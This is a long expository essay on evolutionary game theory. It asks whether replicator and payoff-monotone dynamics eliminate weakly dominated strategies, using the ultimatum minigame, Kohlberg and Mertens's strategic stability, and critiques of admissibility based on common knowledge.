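# Do Evolutionary Dynamics Eliminate Weakly Dominated Strategies?

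## Weak dominance, Nash equilibrium and population dynamics

A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one choice by the opponents. A careful player seems to have no reason to use such a strategy. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens made excluding these strategies a basic requirement of strategic stability, their account of which equilibria rational players could sustain. Evolutionary game theory starts from large populations whose members inherit, copy or learn their strategies, so that strategies with higher payoffs become more common relative to those with lower payoffs.

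Whether the two approaches agree matters to economists because they often defend the assumption of rational players on the ground that trial and error leads ordinary people to behave as if they were rational. Weibull (1998), in *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, described the economic branch of the field as a search for the conditions under which that defence holds. It often fails for weakly dominated strategies, which persist in many models of selection and learning, in some cases even though mutation keeps reintroducing every alternative.

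### Dominance and equilibrium

A finite game consists of a set of players, a list of pure strategies for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of strategies. Players may also mix, choosing among their pure strategies at random with fixed probabilities. One strategy strictly dominates another if its payoff is higher whatever the opponents do. It weakly dominates the other if its payoff is never lower and is higher against at least one choice by the opponents. The dominating strategy may be a mixture.

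Ruling out strictly dominated strategies requires almost no assumptions. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) argue in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that a player who prefers an alternative whatever he thinks the others will do surely won't play the dominated strategy. Weakly dominated strategies are harder to rule out, because they can be best replies to some beliefs. By a 1984 theorem of David Pearce, which Weibull (1995) reproduces in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, a strategy in a two-player game is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best reply to some mixture that gives every one of the opponent's pure strategies positive probability. A weakly dominated strategy is therefore a best reply only for a player who is certain that the opponent will avoid some pure strategy. Admissibility, the requirement that no player use a weakly dominated strategy, amounts to ruling out that certainty.

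In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually use. A strictly dominated strategy can never meet this condition, but a weakly dominated one can, provided the opponents never make the choices against which it does worse.

### The ultimatum minigame

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. They divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) reduce the possible offers to two, high and low. They assume the responder always accepts the high offer, so the responder only decides whether to accept the low one. The resulting minigame has just four cells but still contains the whole problem. Each cell gives the proposer's payoff and then the responder's.

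| | Accept low offers | Refuse low offers |
|---|---|---|
| **High offer** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Low offer** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the offer is high, the responder gets 2 either way. If it is low, the responder gets 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Accepting therefore weakly dominates refusing, and the dominance would be strict without the tie in the top row.

Let $x$ be the probability of a high offer and $y$ the probability that the responder accepts low ones. A high offer earns the proposer 2 and a low offer earns $3y$, so high offers are at least as good whenever $y \le 2/3$. Accepting earns the responder $2x + (1-x) = 1+x$ and refusing earns $2x$, a difference of $1-x$. Three cases then exhaust the possibilities:

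- If $x = 0$, accepting is strictly better, so $y = 1$, and a low offer is indeed the proposer's best reply. This is the equilibrium $S$, at $(x, y) = (0, 1)$.
- If $x$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the proposer must be indifferent, which needs $y = 2/3$. But the responder still strictly prefers to accept, which needs $y = 1$. No equilibrium exists here.
- If $x = 1$, the responder is indifferent and any $y$ is a best reply. The proposer is content with high offers as long as $y \le 2/3$. These equilibria form a line segment, $N$, from $(1, 2/3)$ down to $(1, 0)$.

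Every equilibrium in $N$ leads to a high offer and a payoff of 2 for each player. The equilibria differ only in how often the responder would refuse an offer that nobody makes. Weibull's textbook explains that the Nash equilibria of any finite game fall into finitely many closed, connected sets called components. A component larger than a single point typically arises this way, because a player whose turn never comes can change plans without lowering their payoff.

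Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965 to discard equilibria that rest on such unused plans. A subgame is a part of the game, from some point onward, that could stand as a game on its own. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The minigame has a subgame that starts after a low offer, where the responder chooses between a payoff of 1 from accepting and 0 from rejecting. Accepting is the only equilibrium there. A proposer who foresees this makes the low offer, so $S$ is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole game.

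However, if a responder knows that one of two moves has occurred but can't tell which, no subgame starts at that decision, so subgame perfection adds no requirement there. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten conceded that the earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature and introduced a new concept based on mistakes. In a perturbed game, every player makes mistakes, or trembles, so each strategy has some small minimum probability. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero, for at least one sequence of trembles.

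In the minigame, a proposer who trembles makes a low offer with probability at least $\varepsilon$. Accepting then pays at least $\varepsilon$ more than refusing, so the responder refuses only by mistake. A low offer is therefore worth nearly 3 to the proposer and a high offer 2, so play tends to $S$ as the trembles vanish. This agrees with admissibility, as it must in a two-player game when trembles apply to whole strategies, as they do here. Hillas and Kohlberg note that the perfect equilibria are then exactly those in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy.

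The entry-deterrence game, the one-round version of Selten's 1978 chain-store game, has the same structure. A potential competitor enters a monopolist's market or stays out, and the monopolist yields to an entrant or fights. Entering corresponds to making the low offer in the minigame, and fighting corresponds to refusing it. With the payoffs in Weibull's survey, the competitor stays out if the monopolist would fight at least half the time, while the corresponding threshold for refusal in the minigame is a third.

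### Two populations instead of two players

John Nash had already outlined an interpretation of equilibrium that does not require rational players, which he called the "mass action" interpretation. In a passage of his doctoral thesis that Weibull quotes, each position in the game has a population of participants. One participant is drawn at random from each population for every round, and the participants learn from experience which strategies do well.

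In the population version of the minigame, members of a large population of proposers are randomly matched with members of a large population of responders, and each member always plays the same pure strategy. Now $x$ is the share of proposers who make high offers, and $y$ is the share of responders who accept low ones. The expected payoffs are the same as those computed above.

What remains is a rule for how the shares change. The most common is the replicator dynamics, in which each strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in its own population. The average proposer earns $2x + 3y(1-x)$, so high offers grow at the rate $2 - 2x - 3y(1-x) = (1-x)(2-3y)$. The same subtraction for responders gives acceptance the growth rate $(1-y)(1-x)$. Multiplying each growth rate by the corresponding share yields the equations that Gale and colleagues studied:

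$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2-3y), \qquad \dot{y} = y(1-y)(1-x).$$

The dot stands for the rate of change over time.

These equations come from biology, where payoffs are numbers of offspring and offspring inherit their parent's strategy, but imitation can also produce them. Gale and colleagues modeled people who occasionally compare their latest payoff with an aspiration level and, if it falls short, copy a randomly chosen member of the same population. If aspiration levels are uniformly distributed over the range of possible payoffs, the probability of abandoning a strategy falls linearly as its expected payoff rises. The replicator dynamics then approximate the behavior of a large population that revises in small steps, but only over bounded periods of time.

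Nobody knows the exact rule by which people copy or learn, so theorists prefer results that hold for whole classes of rules. One such class is payoff-monotone dynamics, in which a strategy with a higher payoff always has a higher growth rate, but the difference in growth rates need not be proportional to the difference in payoffs. Viossat (2018), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, gives a convenient family of examples by applying an increasing function to every payoff before computing growth rates. The replicator dynamics are the case in which that function is a straight line.

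All these dynamics multiply existing shares, so a strategy that starts at zero stays at zero, even if it would have done well. Theorists therefore concentrate on interior paths, which start with every strategy present. If an interior path converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. Weibull reports this result for a class of dynamics wider than the payoff-monotone ones. In the minigame, the result leaves $S$ and all of $N$ as possible limits.

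### Why the pressure against refusing fades

The equation for responders becomes clearer in terms of the ratio of accepters to refusers, $y/(1-y)$. Its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = 1-x.$$

The right-hand side is the share of low offers, so selection against refusing is proportional to how often responders face the only situation in which refusing lowers their payoff. The ratio of accepters to refusers doubles in about 1.4 units of time when half of all offers are low, and in about 69 units when one offer in a hundred is low.

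Low offers may meanwhile be disappearing. If only half of the responders accept them, a low offer earns 1.5 on average, against 2 for a high one, so proposers abandon it. If 1 percent of offers are still low at that point, they die out at a rate of about 0.5, and the total remaining selection pressure against refusing is roughly $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. This raises the share of accepters from 50 percent to only about 50.5 percent before low offers disappear, so refusing survives.

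Conversely, if the share of low offers stays above some positive level, the pressure against refusing accumulates without limit and refusing must vanish. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* makes the same point about the entry game, where "fight" goes extinct under the replicator dynamics if "enter" survives.

 The general form of this result, according to *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012), requires all players to follow the same dynamics.

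Selten's trembles lead to a different answer because a rational responder reacts to the sign of a payoff difference, while a population under selection reacts to its size. An advantage of one in a million is enough to determine a rational responder's choice but barely changes the population shares. In the foreword to Weibull's textbook, Ken Binmore drew the general lesson that selection nearly always works against behaviour that theorists label irrational, but with very unequal force, and that strong pressures can carry a population to an equilibrium before weak ones have much effect. The argument depends on smooth adjustment. Gale and colleagues exclude pure best-reply dynamics, in which even a tiny payoff difference makes all responders switch to acceptance at once.

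### Three meanings of "eliminated"

Theorists have used "eliminate" in three senses when asking whether evolution eliminates weakly dominated strategies, which explains some of the apparent conflict between their results.

In the strictest sense, a strategy is eliminated if its share tends to zero on every interior path. A single interior path that ends in $N$ with some refusers left is enough to show that selection does not eliminate refusers in this sense.

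A strategy can also be called eliminated if no stable state contains it, but the answer then depends on the kind of stability. A state is Lyapunov stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close, and asymptotically stable if nearby paths also converge to it. Suppose all offers are high and half of the responders would accept a low one. A few stray low offers die out before they shift the responders much, so this state is Lyapunov stable. But if the share of accepters moves from 50 to 51 percent while all offers stay high, no payoff difference pushes it back, so the state is not asymptotically stable. Gale and colleagues proved that $S$ is the only asymptotically stable state of the minigame under the replicator dynamics, and that every point of $N$ except the endpoint at $y = 2/3$ is Lyapunov stable. Refusing therefore survives in a continuum of Lyapunov stable states, though in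 no asymptotically stable one.

Because the population can move freely along $N$, small disturbances have unusual influence there. Drift is the change in shares that mutation or error causes where payoff differences are zero or very small. A small, steady inflow of mutants alters the equations, and we then ask which states are stable under the altered equations as the inflow approaches zero.

The remaining meaning of elimination applies to finite populations with random mutations, where no state lasts forever. As Weibull's survey explains, a run of small shocks can add up to a large one and move the population from near one equilibrium to near another. Over a long enough time, the fraction of time the population spends in each state does not depend on where it started. A state is stochastically stable if this fraction has a positive limit as the mutation rate goes to zero. A strategy is eliminated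 in this sense if no stochastically stable state contains it.

Gale and colleagues gave opposite answers for two time horizons. In the long run, learning may converge on an equilibrium, and they argued that refusal can persist. In the "ultralong run", random shocks move the population between equilibria, and they expected the subgame-perfect equilibrium to prevail. They did not regard the replicator dynamics as a useful model of the ultralong run, which they guessed lasts too long to be relevant to any laboratory experiment.

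## Up to 1986: why Kohlberg and Mertens excluded weakly dominated strategies

Admissibility began as a rule in the statistical decision theory that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, in which a statistician chooses a procedure without knowing the true state of nature. A procedure is admissible if no other has an expected loss at least as low in every state and lower in some state. Kenneth Arrow discussed Wald's approach for economists in his 1951 survey of theories of choice under uncertainty. One of the axioms for individual choice in R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) was that every optimal act must be admissible.

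In a game, the opponents' strategies take the place of the states of nature, and the definition carries over unchanged. But opponents have reasons for their choices, so a player who works out those reasons may be able to rule out some of their strategies. A statistician can't rule out a state of nature this way, because no one chooses it. Most of the later problems with admissibility in games come from this difference.

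### Six requirements for a solution

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing and whether every game has one. An equilibrium is self-enforcing in their sense if rational players who expect it have no reason to depart from it, even after thinking through what a departure would mean. They listed six requirements for a solution, which they allowed to be a set of equilibria:

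- Existence: every game has at least one solution.
- Connectedness: every solution is a connected set.
- Backwards induction: a solution of a game tree contains an equilibrium that also prescribes rational choices at points that play doesn't reach.
- Invariance: games with the same reduced normal form have the same solutions. The reduced normal form is the payoff table without any pure strategy that merely duplicates another strategy or a mixture of others.
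- Admissibility: no equilibrium in a solution uses a weakly dominated strategy.
- Iterated dominance: a solution still contains a solution of the smaller game after the deletion of a dominated strategy.

Of the last two requirements, admissibility restricts which strategies players use within a solution, and iterated dominance restricts how the solution may change when a strategy is removed from the game.

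### Two arguments for admissibility

Kohlberg and Mertens's first argument for admissibility appealed to the authority of decision theory. If a careful person facing nature rejects weakly dominated acts, a theorist who permits them in games has to explain why facing opponents calls for less caution. Given Pearce's theorem, this is equivalent to assuming that a rational player never treats an opposing strategy as impossible. Hillas and Kohlberg put it more modestly, saying that strategies a player gives zero weight still matter, at least for breaking ties. If a responder in the minigame expects only high offers, even a tiny chance of a low one determines which of her strategies is better.

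The second argument assumes invariance, which means that a game's solutions depend only on its payoff table. Suppose that strategy $s$ weakly dominates strategy $t$. We can redraw the game tree so that the player first decides whether to use one of these two or something else. The opponents then make their choices, and the player picks between $s$ and $t$ only if their payoffs differ given those choices. Whenever they differ, $s$ has the higher payoff, so picking $t$ is a strictly dominated move. The redrawn tree has the same payoff table as the original game, because it skips the choice between $s$ and $t$ only where that choice would change nothing. By invariance, a rational player can't use $t$ in the original game either.

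The minigame's payoff table fits two such trees. In one, the responder commits to a policy before hearing the offer, and refusing low offers is only weakly dominated. In the other, the responder hears the offer first and chooses only after a low one, when refusing means giving up a payoff of 1 and getting nothing in return.

This second argument does not rely on a general principle of caution, but it has other premises. One is invariance, which Hillas and Kohlberg defend on the ground that a change in the game that doesn't affect any player's incentives shouldn't affect the self-enforcing solutions. Not every theorist accepts invariance; John Harsanyi and Selten, for example, insisted on working with the game tree. Sequential equilibrium, a refinement that requires sensible choices and beliefs at every decision point, can select different solutions when one choice among three options is split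 into two successive choices between two.

The argument also requires that rational players avoid planning a strictly dominated move, even at a point they don't expect to reach. In the equilibria of $N$, nobody makes a low offer, so a responder who plans to refuse one gives up nothing. Critics of backward induction have questioned similar premises. They ask why players should still trust one another's rationality at a point that only an irrational move could have led to. That doubt has little force in the redrawn tree, because the player who chooses between $s$ and $t$ knows that $s$ gives a higher payoff. Nobody moves afterwards, so the opponents' rationality no longer matters.

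The redrawing also requires that $s$ and $t$ give every player the same payoff wherever they give the same payoff to the player who chooses between them. The following game violates this condition.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

T weakly dominates B for the row player, because the two tie against L and T is better against R. But against L, the column player gets 1 if the row player chooses T and 0 if she chooses B. A tree that skips the row player's decision after L would have to assign the column player a single payoff, which would change the table. A broader notion of equivalence that Mertens later adopted avoids this problem here. Adding 1 to the column player's payoffs throughout row B doesn't affect that player's incentives, and each player then gets the same payoff after L whether the row player chooses T or B. If T and B tied in several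 columns, one such adjustment might not be enough. The argument from decision theory covers all these cases without adjustment.

### Hyperstable, fully stable and stable sets

Kohlberg and Mertens considered three definitions of a solution. Under each, a solution is a minimal closed set of Nash equilibria such that every slightly disturbed game has an equilibrium near the set. The definitions differ only in which disturbances they allow.

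A hyperstable set survives all small changes in payoffs, both in the original game and in every game with the same reduced normal form. This is a demanding test, yet it can force weakly dominated strategies into a solution. In the game above, the equilibria are all the pairs in which the column player plays L and the row player plays T at least half the time. Suppose the payoff to the row player at (B, L) rises from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$. B is now better against L, R is better against B, T is better against R, and L is better against T. The players can settle only on mixtures. The column player is indifferent if the row player chooses T and B equally often, and the row player is indifferent if the probability $q$ of L satisfies

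$$1 = q(1+\varepsilon), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this unique equilibrium approaches the one in which the column player plays L and the row player uses B half the time. Every hyperstable set must therefore include that equilibrium, even though B is weakly dominated in the undisturbed game.

The definition of a fully stable set keeps the payoffs fixed and disturbs the strategies instead. It confines each player to a convex polyhedron of strategies that lies inside the full set and nearly fills it, so a player's mistakes may depend on the intended strategy. Suppose we add a third row, C, that gives both players 0 in either column. Suppose also that a row player who intends T slips to C with probability 2 percent, one who intends B slips to C with probability 1 percent, and all other slips are far rarer. Intending T now yields about 0.98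 whatever the column player does. Intending B yields about $0.99q$, which is higher once $q$ exceeds roughly 0.99, because the extra slips from T outweigh its tiny advantage when R is rare. The players go round the same cycle as before, and in the only equilibrium they again mix, with B used about half the time. This remains true if all the slips shrink towards zero in suitable proportions, so a fully stable set must contain an equilibrium that uses B.

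Stable sets, the definition that Kohlberg and Mertens kept for the sake of admissibility, allow each player only one pattern of mistakes. With some small probability $\delta$, a completely mixed strategy $\sigma$, one that uses every pure strategy, replaces whatever the player intended. T and B now carry identical mistakes, and the difference between their payoffs is

$$(1-\delta)\times \Pr(\mathrm{R}).$$

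The column player's mistakes keep the probability of R above zero, so the difference is positive and B is strictly dominated in the disturbed game. In any equilibrium of that game, the row player therefore plays B only by mistake. The same is true in any finite game, because a weakly dominated strategy does strictly worse than the strategy that dominates it when opponents play every pure strategy with positive probability. Since a minimal set contains only limits of such disturbed equilibria, every equilibrium in a stable set is admissible.

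The three definitions agree in the ultimatum minigame, so the case against refusing there doesn't depend on which one we choose. $S$ satisfies all three because each player loses by deviating alone, even after small disturbances. $N$ fails all three because accepting becomes strictly dominant if the responder gets a slight bonus for accepting when the offer is high, or if the proposer trembles, and then only $S$ remains.

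The argument does depend on the players being certain about the payoffs. Hillas and Kohlberg report a 1988 result by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine that every Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing if an unexpected move can indicate that the game differs from the one described, including in the payoffs of players other than the one who moved. For instance, if the few low offers occur mainly in encounters where the responder gains by refusing, planning to refuse is a best reply to those offers. Hillas and Kohlberg avoid this conclusion by assuming that the description of the game already includes all uncertainty about it.

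### Deletion order and the limits of games

A solution concept that selects a single equilibrium in every game cannot satisfy both admissibility and iterated dominance. Kohlberg and Mertens give an example that shows why, and Hillas and Kohlberg repeat it.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

T strictly dominates both M and B, and the column player is indifferent between L and R when the row player plays T. If B is deleted first, L weakly dominates R in the remaining game, and admissibility leaves only (T, L), where the row player gets 3. If M is deleted first, R weakly dominates L, and admissibility leaves only (T, R), where the row player gets 2. Iterated dominance requires the solution of the original game to contain a solution of each smaller game, so the original solution must contain both (T, L) and (T, R).

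Hillas and Kohlberg argue that the two requirements conflict because admissibility treats unused strategies as relevant for breaking ties, while iterated dominance treats some of them as irrelevant. They keep both requirements and conclude that it was a mistake to demand a single equilibrium. In many games, a player can choose well without a precise view of what another player would do. Here the row player should play T whatever the column player does. The column player's choice depends on the relative likelihood of the mistakes M and B, which the game does not determine.

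Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, notes that Kohlberg and Mertens considered and rejected a simpler procedure, which deletes the weakly dominated strategies first and then applies a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium to the rest. One can replace a cell of the payoff table with a constant-sum game whose value equals the payoffs in that cell. This leaves the stakes unchanged but can change the dominance comparisons used in the first step.

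A solution concept that respects admissibility and gives every game a solution also cannot be upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that whenever a sequence of games converges to a limit game and their solutions converge too, the limit of the solutions is a solution of the limit game. The set of Nash equilibria has this property. In the earlier two-row game, where the row player's payoff from (B, L) is $1+\varepsilon$, B is admissible for every positive $\varepsilon$, and in the only equilibrium the row player plays B half the time. At $\varepsilon = 0$, B becomes weakly dominated, so admissibility excludes the equilibrium to which all the others converge. This discontinuity is a serious defect for anyone who knows payoffs only approximately, because an immeasurably small difference in one payoff determines whether the solution allows B at all.

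### What Mertens repaired

Stable sets failed two of the requirements that had motivated them, connectedness and backwards induction. In the three-row game, L is the better reply if the row player slips more often to M than to B, and R is better if the slips to B are more frequent. The equilibria (T, L) and (T, R) together cover every pattern of mistakes, so the minimal set consists of two separate points and isn't connected. For backwards induction, according to Hillas and Kohlberg, Faruk Gul supplied a game in which a stable set leads to a different outcome from the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. They add that Kohlberg and Mertens knew the shortcomings of their definition and regarded it as a first attempt.

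In *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1990), Hillas tried to satisfy the original requirements by disturbing the players' best replies instead of their strategies. Hillas and Kohlberg later acknowledged difficulties with the definition's invariance and an error in one of the paper's proofs, and regarded the definition as a rough approximation to those that Mertens published from 1987 onwards.

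Mertens kept the disturbances that define stable sets but changed the test a set must pass. The new test uses a graph that places above each small disturbance all the equilibria of the disturbed game. A connected piece of this graph must cover all the disturbances near zero. It must also cover them robustly, so that a continuous deformation that leaves the edges in place can't open a gap in the coverage. Mertens stated the exact condition in algebraic topology, in several versions. The solution is the set of equilibria that the piece approaches as the disturbances vanish. In the three-row game, the piece that joins L to R passes through all mixtures of the two, which are best replies when slips to M and B are equally likely. The solution is therefore the whole segment, which is connected.

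These sets satisfy all six of the original requirements and some new ones, such as the requirement that players' behavior shouldn't depend on a separate game played by unrelated players. Admissibility is part of the framework from the start, because Mertens's notion of equivalence compares two games only by the players' best replies to completely mixed strategies, and a weakly dominated strategy is never a best reply to one of those. The repair therefore still excludes weakly dominated strategies, and the jump at $\varepsilon = 0$ remains.

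### Caution and common knowledge

Another objection is that if everyone knows rational players avoid weakly dominated strategies, a player can rule out some of what the opponents might do, but the reason for avoiding these strategies was that a player can't rule anything out.

Samuelson proved that this tension is an inconsistency. An event is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. His model describes possible worlds and specifies which of them each player can tell apart. A player who applies admissibility may choose exactly the strategies that aren't weakly dominated against the set of strategies the opponent plays in the worlds the player considers possible.

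The two-row game in its original form is one of Samuelson's examples. If the row player thinks R is possible, only T is admissible. A column player who knows this plays L. But a row player who knows that the column player will play L gets 1 from either row, so B is admissible again. Once B is possible, R is admissible for the column player, and the argument starts over. Samuelson proved that no model of this kind can make admissibility common knowledge in this game.

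Other games have too many answers instead of none. In the next game, also Samuelson's, each player has two strategies, one of which weakly dominates the other.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 3, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Common knowledge of admissibility does not select T and L, as one would expect it to. If the row player knows that the column player will choose L, B is as good as T and nothing excludes it. When the players know each other's options, two possibilities are consistent, and admissibility gives no reason to prefer one to the other. In one, the row player may use either row and the column player uses L. In the other, the row player uses T and the column player may use either column.

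Neither problem arises in the ultimatum minigame. If responders are sure that offers are high, they may refuse low ones. But then proposers can't be sure that a low offer would be accepted, so both offers are admissible for them, and responders can't be sure that offers are high. The only consistent possibility is that proposers make low offers and responders accept them. Samuelson's objection therefore doesn't support the equilibria in $N$.

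The contradiction arises because a player must be free to choose every strategy that admissibility doesn't exclude. Samuelson considered requiring only that players stay within the undominated strategies, which would remove the contradiction but leave multiple answers. He objected that some strategies would then be missing for reasons other than admissibility, and he wanted to know what admissibility implies by itself. This is a fair defence of his question, but it limits what the result proves against Kohlberg and Mertens, who combined admissibility with several other requirements and never proposed to derive everything from common knowledge of it.

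Some theorists responded by weakening common knowledge. Eddie Dekel and Fudenberg assumed that players have small doubts about one another's payoffs, and Tilman Börgers assumed that rationality is almost common knowledge. Both arrived at a procedure that deletes weakly dominated strategies once, then deletes strictly dominated ones until none remain. Hillas and Kohlberg consider this the only well-motivated strengthening of what common knowledge of rationality already implies. It keeps admissibility but drops the later rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. In the two-row game, it removes B and then R, leaving (T, L).

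Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, instead changed the definition of belief. Their players hold a lexicographic probability system, an ordered list of hypotheses in which each is infinitely more likely than the next. The row player's main hypothesis might be that the column player chooses L, with R as a secondary hypothesis. T and B do equally well under the first, so the row player chooses T because it does better under the second. A player "assumes" an event if the event is infinitely more likely than its opposite. The row player can therefore assume that the column player is rational and will choose L, without excluding R. This makes caution compatible with confidence in the opponent's rationality, but it replaces knowledge with something weaker.

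This approach also has a limit: it can justify any finite number of rounds of deletion, but not deletion without end. Brandenburger and colleagues studied models rich enough to contain every possible cautious belief and at least one incautious one. They included incautious beliefs because a player who rules nothing out should also allow that the opponent might. In such a model, if players are rational, assume that the others are rational, and so on for $m$ levels, they choose exactly the strategies that survive $m+1$ rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. They also proved that nobody can satisfy infinitely many levels at once if similar types of player hold similar beliefs and at least one player has something at stake. Each additional level requires the player to treat a smaller event as infinitely more likely than everything outside it, and a player with a finite list of hypotheses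 can do this only finitely many times.

*Common assumption of rationality* later showed that some equally rich models do allow all the levels together if they drop the continuity condition. The strategies chosen in these models survive every round of deletion. The paper also found that each of these models has the same types and beliefs as some continuous one, so the impossibility seems to come from how a model arranges its types rather than from what the types believe. Barelli and Galanis (2013), in *Admissibility and event-rationality*, do without infinitely small probabilities. Their players use special sets of events to break ties between strategies that are otherwise equally good. Cubitt and Sugden propose a procedure that deletes more than strict dominance does but avoids the conceptual problems of repeated weak dominance.

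Dekel and Fudenberg, Börgers, and Brandenburger and colleagues all keep the first round of deletion of weakly dominated strategies. They differ mainly over how far players may then rely on one another's caution, which gives more reason to doubt the requirement of iterated dominance than to doubt admissibility.

### Strategic stability and evolutionary stability

Kohlberg and Mertens noted that strategic stability is distinct from dynamic stability and from the evolutionary stability that biologists study. A strategically stable set survives when rational players recalculate their best replies in a slightly different game, and its definition involves no process of adjustment. Whether one kind of stability implies the other therefore has to be proved, and Jeroen Swinkels and later authors proved such links for particular kinds of dynamics.

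A population in which refusers survive therefore doesn't contradict Kohlberg and Mertens' claim. Hillas and Kohlberg make the limits of that claim explicit. They ask only which behaviour is self-enforcing among rational players, and they don't claim that the strategies people actually play will meet the same requirements. They treat the evolutionary approach as a separate interpretation of equilibrium.

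The evolutionary objection applies when someone uses stable sets to predict the behaviour of people who learn by trial and error. A step in each of Kohlberg and Mertens's arguments then fails. The argument from decision theory assumes a player who lets even the remotest possibility break a tie, whereas selection against refusing depends on how often low offers are made. The argument from invariance turns refusing into a strictly dominated move, but in a population that makes no low offers, nobody reaches the point where that move would lower their payoff.

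A population with steady mutation need not behave like the perturbed games that define a stable set. Mutation can produce low offers and new refusers at comparable rates, whereas a rational responder who trembles still accepts whenever the choice is deliberate. Gale and colleagues therefore rejected the demand that an equilibrium survive every perturbation. Samuelson suspected that common knowledge, rather than admissibility, was the assumption to give up, and named evolutionary arguments as one possible alternative.

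## 1980 to 1992: selection removes strictly but not weakly dominated strategies

In 1980 the mathematician Ethan Akin proved that the replicator dynamics drive the share of every strictly dominated pure strategy to zero if every strategy is present at the start. A strictly dominated strategy can still grow at first, because a strategy grows whenever it earns more than the population average. Suppose that three strategies always earn 3, 2 and 1, and that 98 percent of the population uses the worst one while 1 percent uses each of the others. The average payoff is 1.03, so the middle strategy at first grows at a rate of 0.97, although the best one strictly dominates it.

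### The log-ratio argument

The proof, which Weibull sets out in his textbook, compares the two shares with each other instead of with the average. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the shares of two strategies in the same population, and $u_i$ and $u_j$ their current expected payoffs. Under the replicator dynamics, the population average cancels when we subtract one growth rate from the other:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_i}{x_j} = u_i - u_j.$$

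If $i$ strictly dominates $j$, the right-hand side is always positive. It also can't come arbitrarily close to zero. The expected difference is a weighted average of the differences in the payoff table, so it is never less than the smallest of them, which we can call $\varepsilon$. The log ratio therefore rises by at least $\varepsilon$ per unit of time. Since $x_i$ can't exceed 1, it follows that

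$$x_j(t) \le \frac{x_j(0)}{x_i(0)}\,e^{-\varepsilon t}.$$

The dominated strategy's share may grow for a while, but this bound eventually forces it to zero. This happens even if the other strategies' shares never converge, as when the populations cycle forever.

John Nachbar extended the result in 1990 to all payoff-monotone dynamics when one pure strategy strictly dominates another. The dominating strategy then has the higher growth rate in every state, and if growth rates vary continuously with the state, the difference has a positive minimum. The rest of the proof is the same.

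Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, extended the argument to iterated deletion. Once a strictly dominated strategy has nearly vanished from one population, it hardly affects payoffs in the other. A strategy that did well only against the vanishing one then earns less than some alternative by at least a fixed positive amount, so the log-ratio argument applies to it from then on. Because the game has finitely many strategies, the process ends after finitely many rounds.

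### Where the argument fails in the minigame

Under weak dominance the payoff difference is never negative, but it can shrink towards zero. In the ultimatum minigame it equals the share of low offers, so refusers survive if low offers disappear fast enough. The minigame is simple enough to show exactly when that happens. Dividing the equation for $\dot{x}$ by the one for $\dot{y}$ removes time and leaves

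$$\frac{dx}{dy} = \frac{x(2-3y)}{y(1-y)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{dx}{x} = \left(\frac{2}{y} - \frac{1}{1-y}\right)dy.$$

Integrating both sides gives $\ln x = 2\ln y + \ln(1-y)$ plus a constant. The quantity

$$K = \frac{y^2(1-y)}{x}$$

therefore keeps its initial value along every interior path.

The share of accepters always rises, because some offers are always low. As $y$ rises, $x$ follows the curve $y^2(1-y)/K$. The numerator increases until $y = 2/3$, where it equals $4/27$, or about 0.148, and then decreases to zero. The outcome depends on whether high offers take over before $y$ gets to two-thirds:

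- If $y$ starts below $2/3$ and $K < 4/27$, then $x$ tends to 1 while $y$ is still below $2/3$. The path ends in $N$, at the value of $y$ below $2/3$ that solves $y^2(1-y) = K$.
- If $y$ starts below $2/3$ and $K > 4/27$, high offers peak at a share of $4/(27K)$, which is less than 1. They then decline, and the path ends at $S$.
- If $y$ starts at $2/3$ or above, low offers are at least as profitable from the beginning, and the path again ends at $S$.

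If $y$ starts below $2/3$ and $K$ is exactly $4/27$, the path ends at the upper endpoint of $N$. The starting points below show the range of outcomes.

| High offers at start | Accepters at start | $K$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.070 | $N$, with 32% accepting |
| 90% | 50% | 0.139 | $N$, with 57% accepting |
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | $S$, after high offers peak at 59% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 | $N$, with 38% accepting |

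On the first path, the total pressure against refusing over all time is only about 0.1, so the ratio of accepters to refusers rises by about a tenth. In the limit, 68 percent of responders would still refuse a low offer. The last path is more surprising because nine in ten offers are low at the start, when the pressure against refusing is strongest. But only a tenth of responders accept low offers, so a low offer earns 0.3 on average, compared with 2 for a high one, and low offers collapse before responders adapt.

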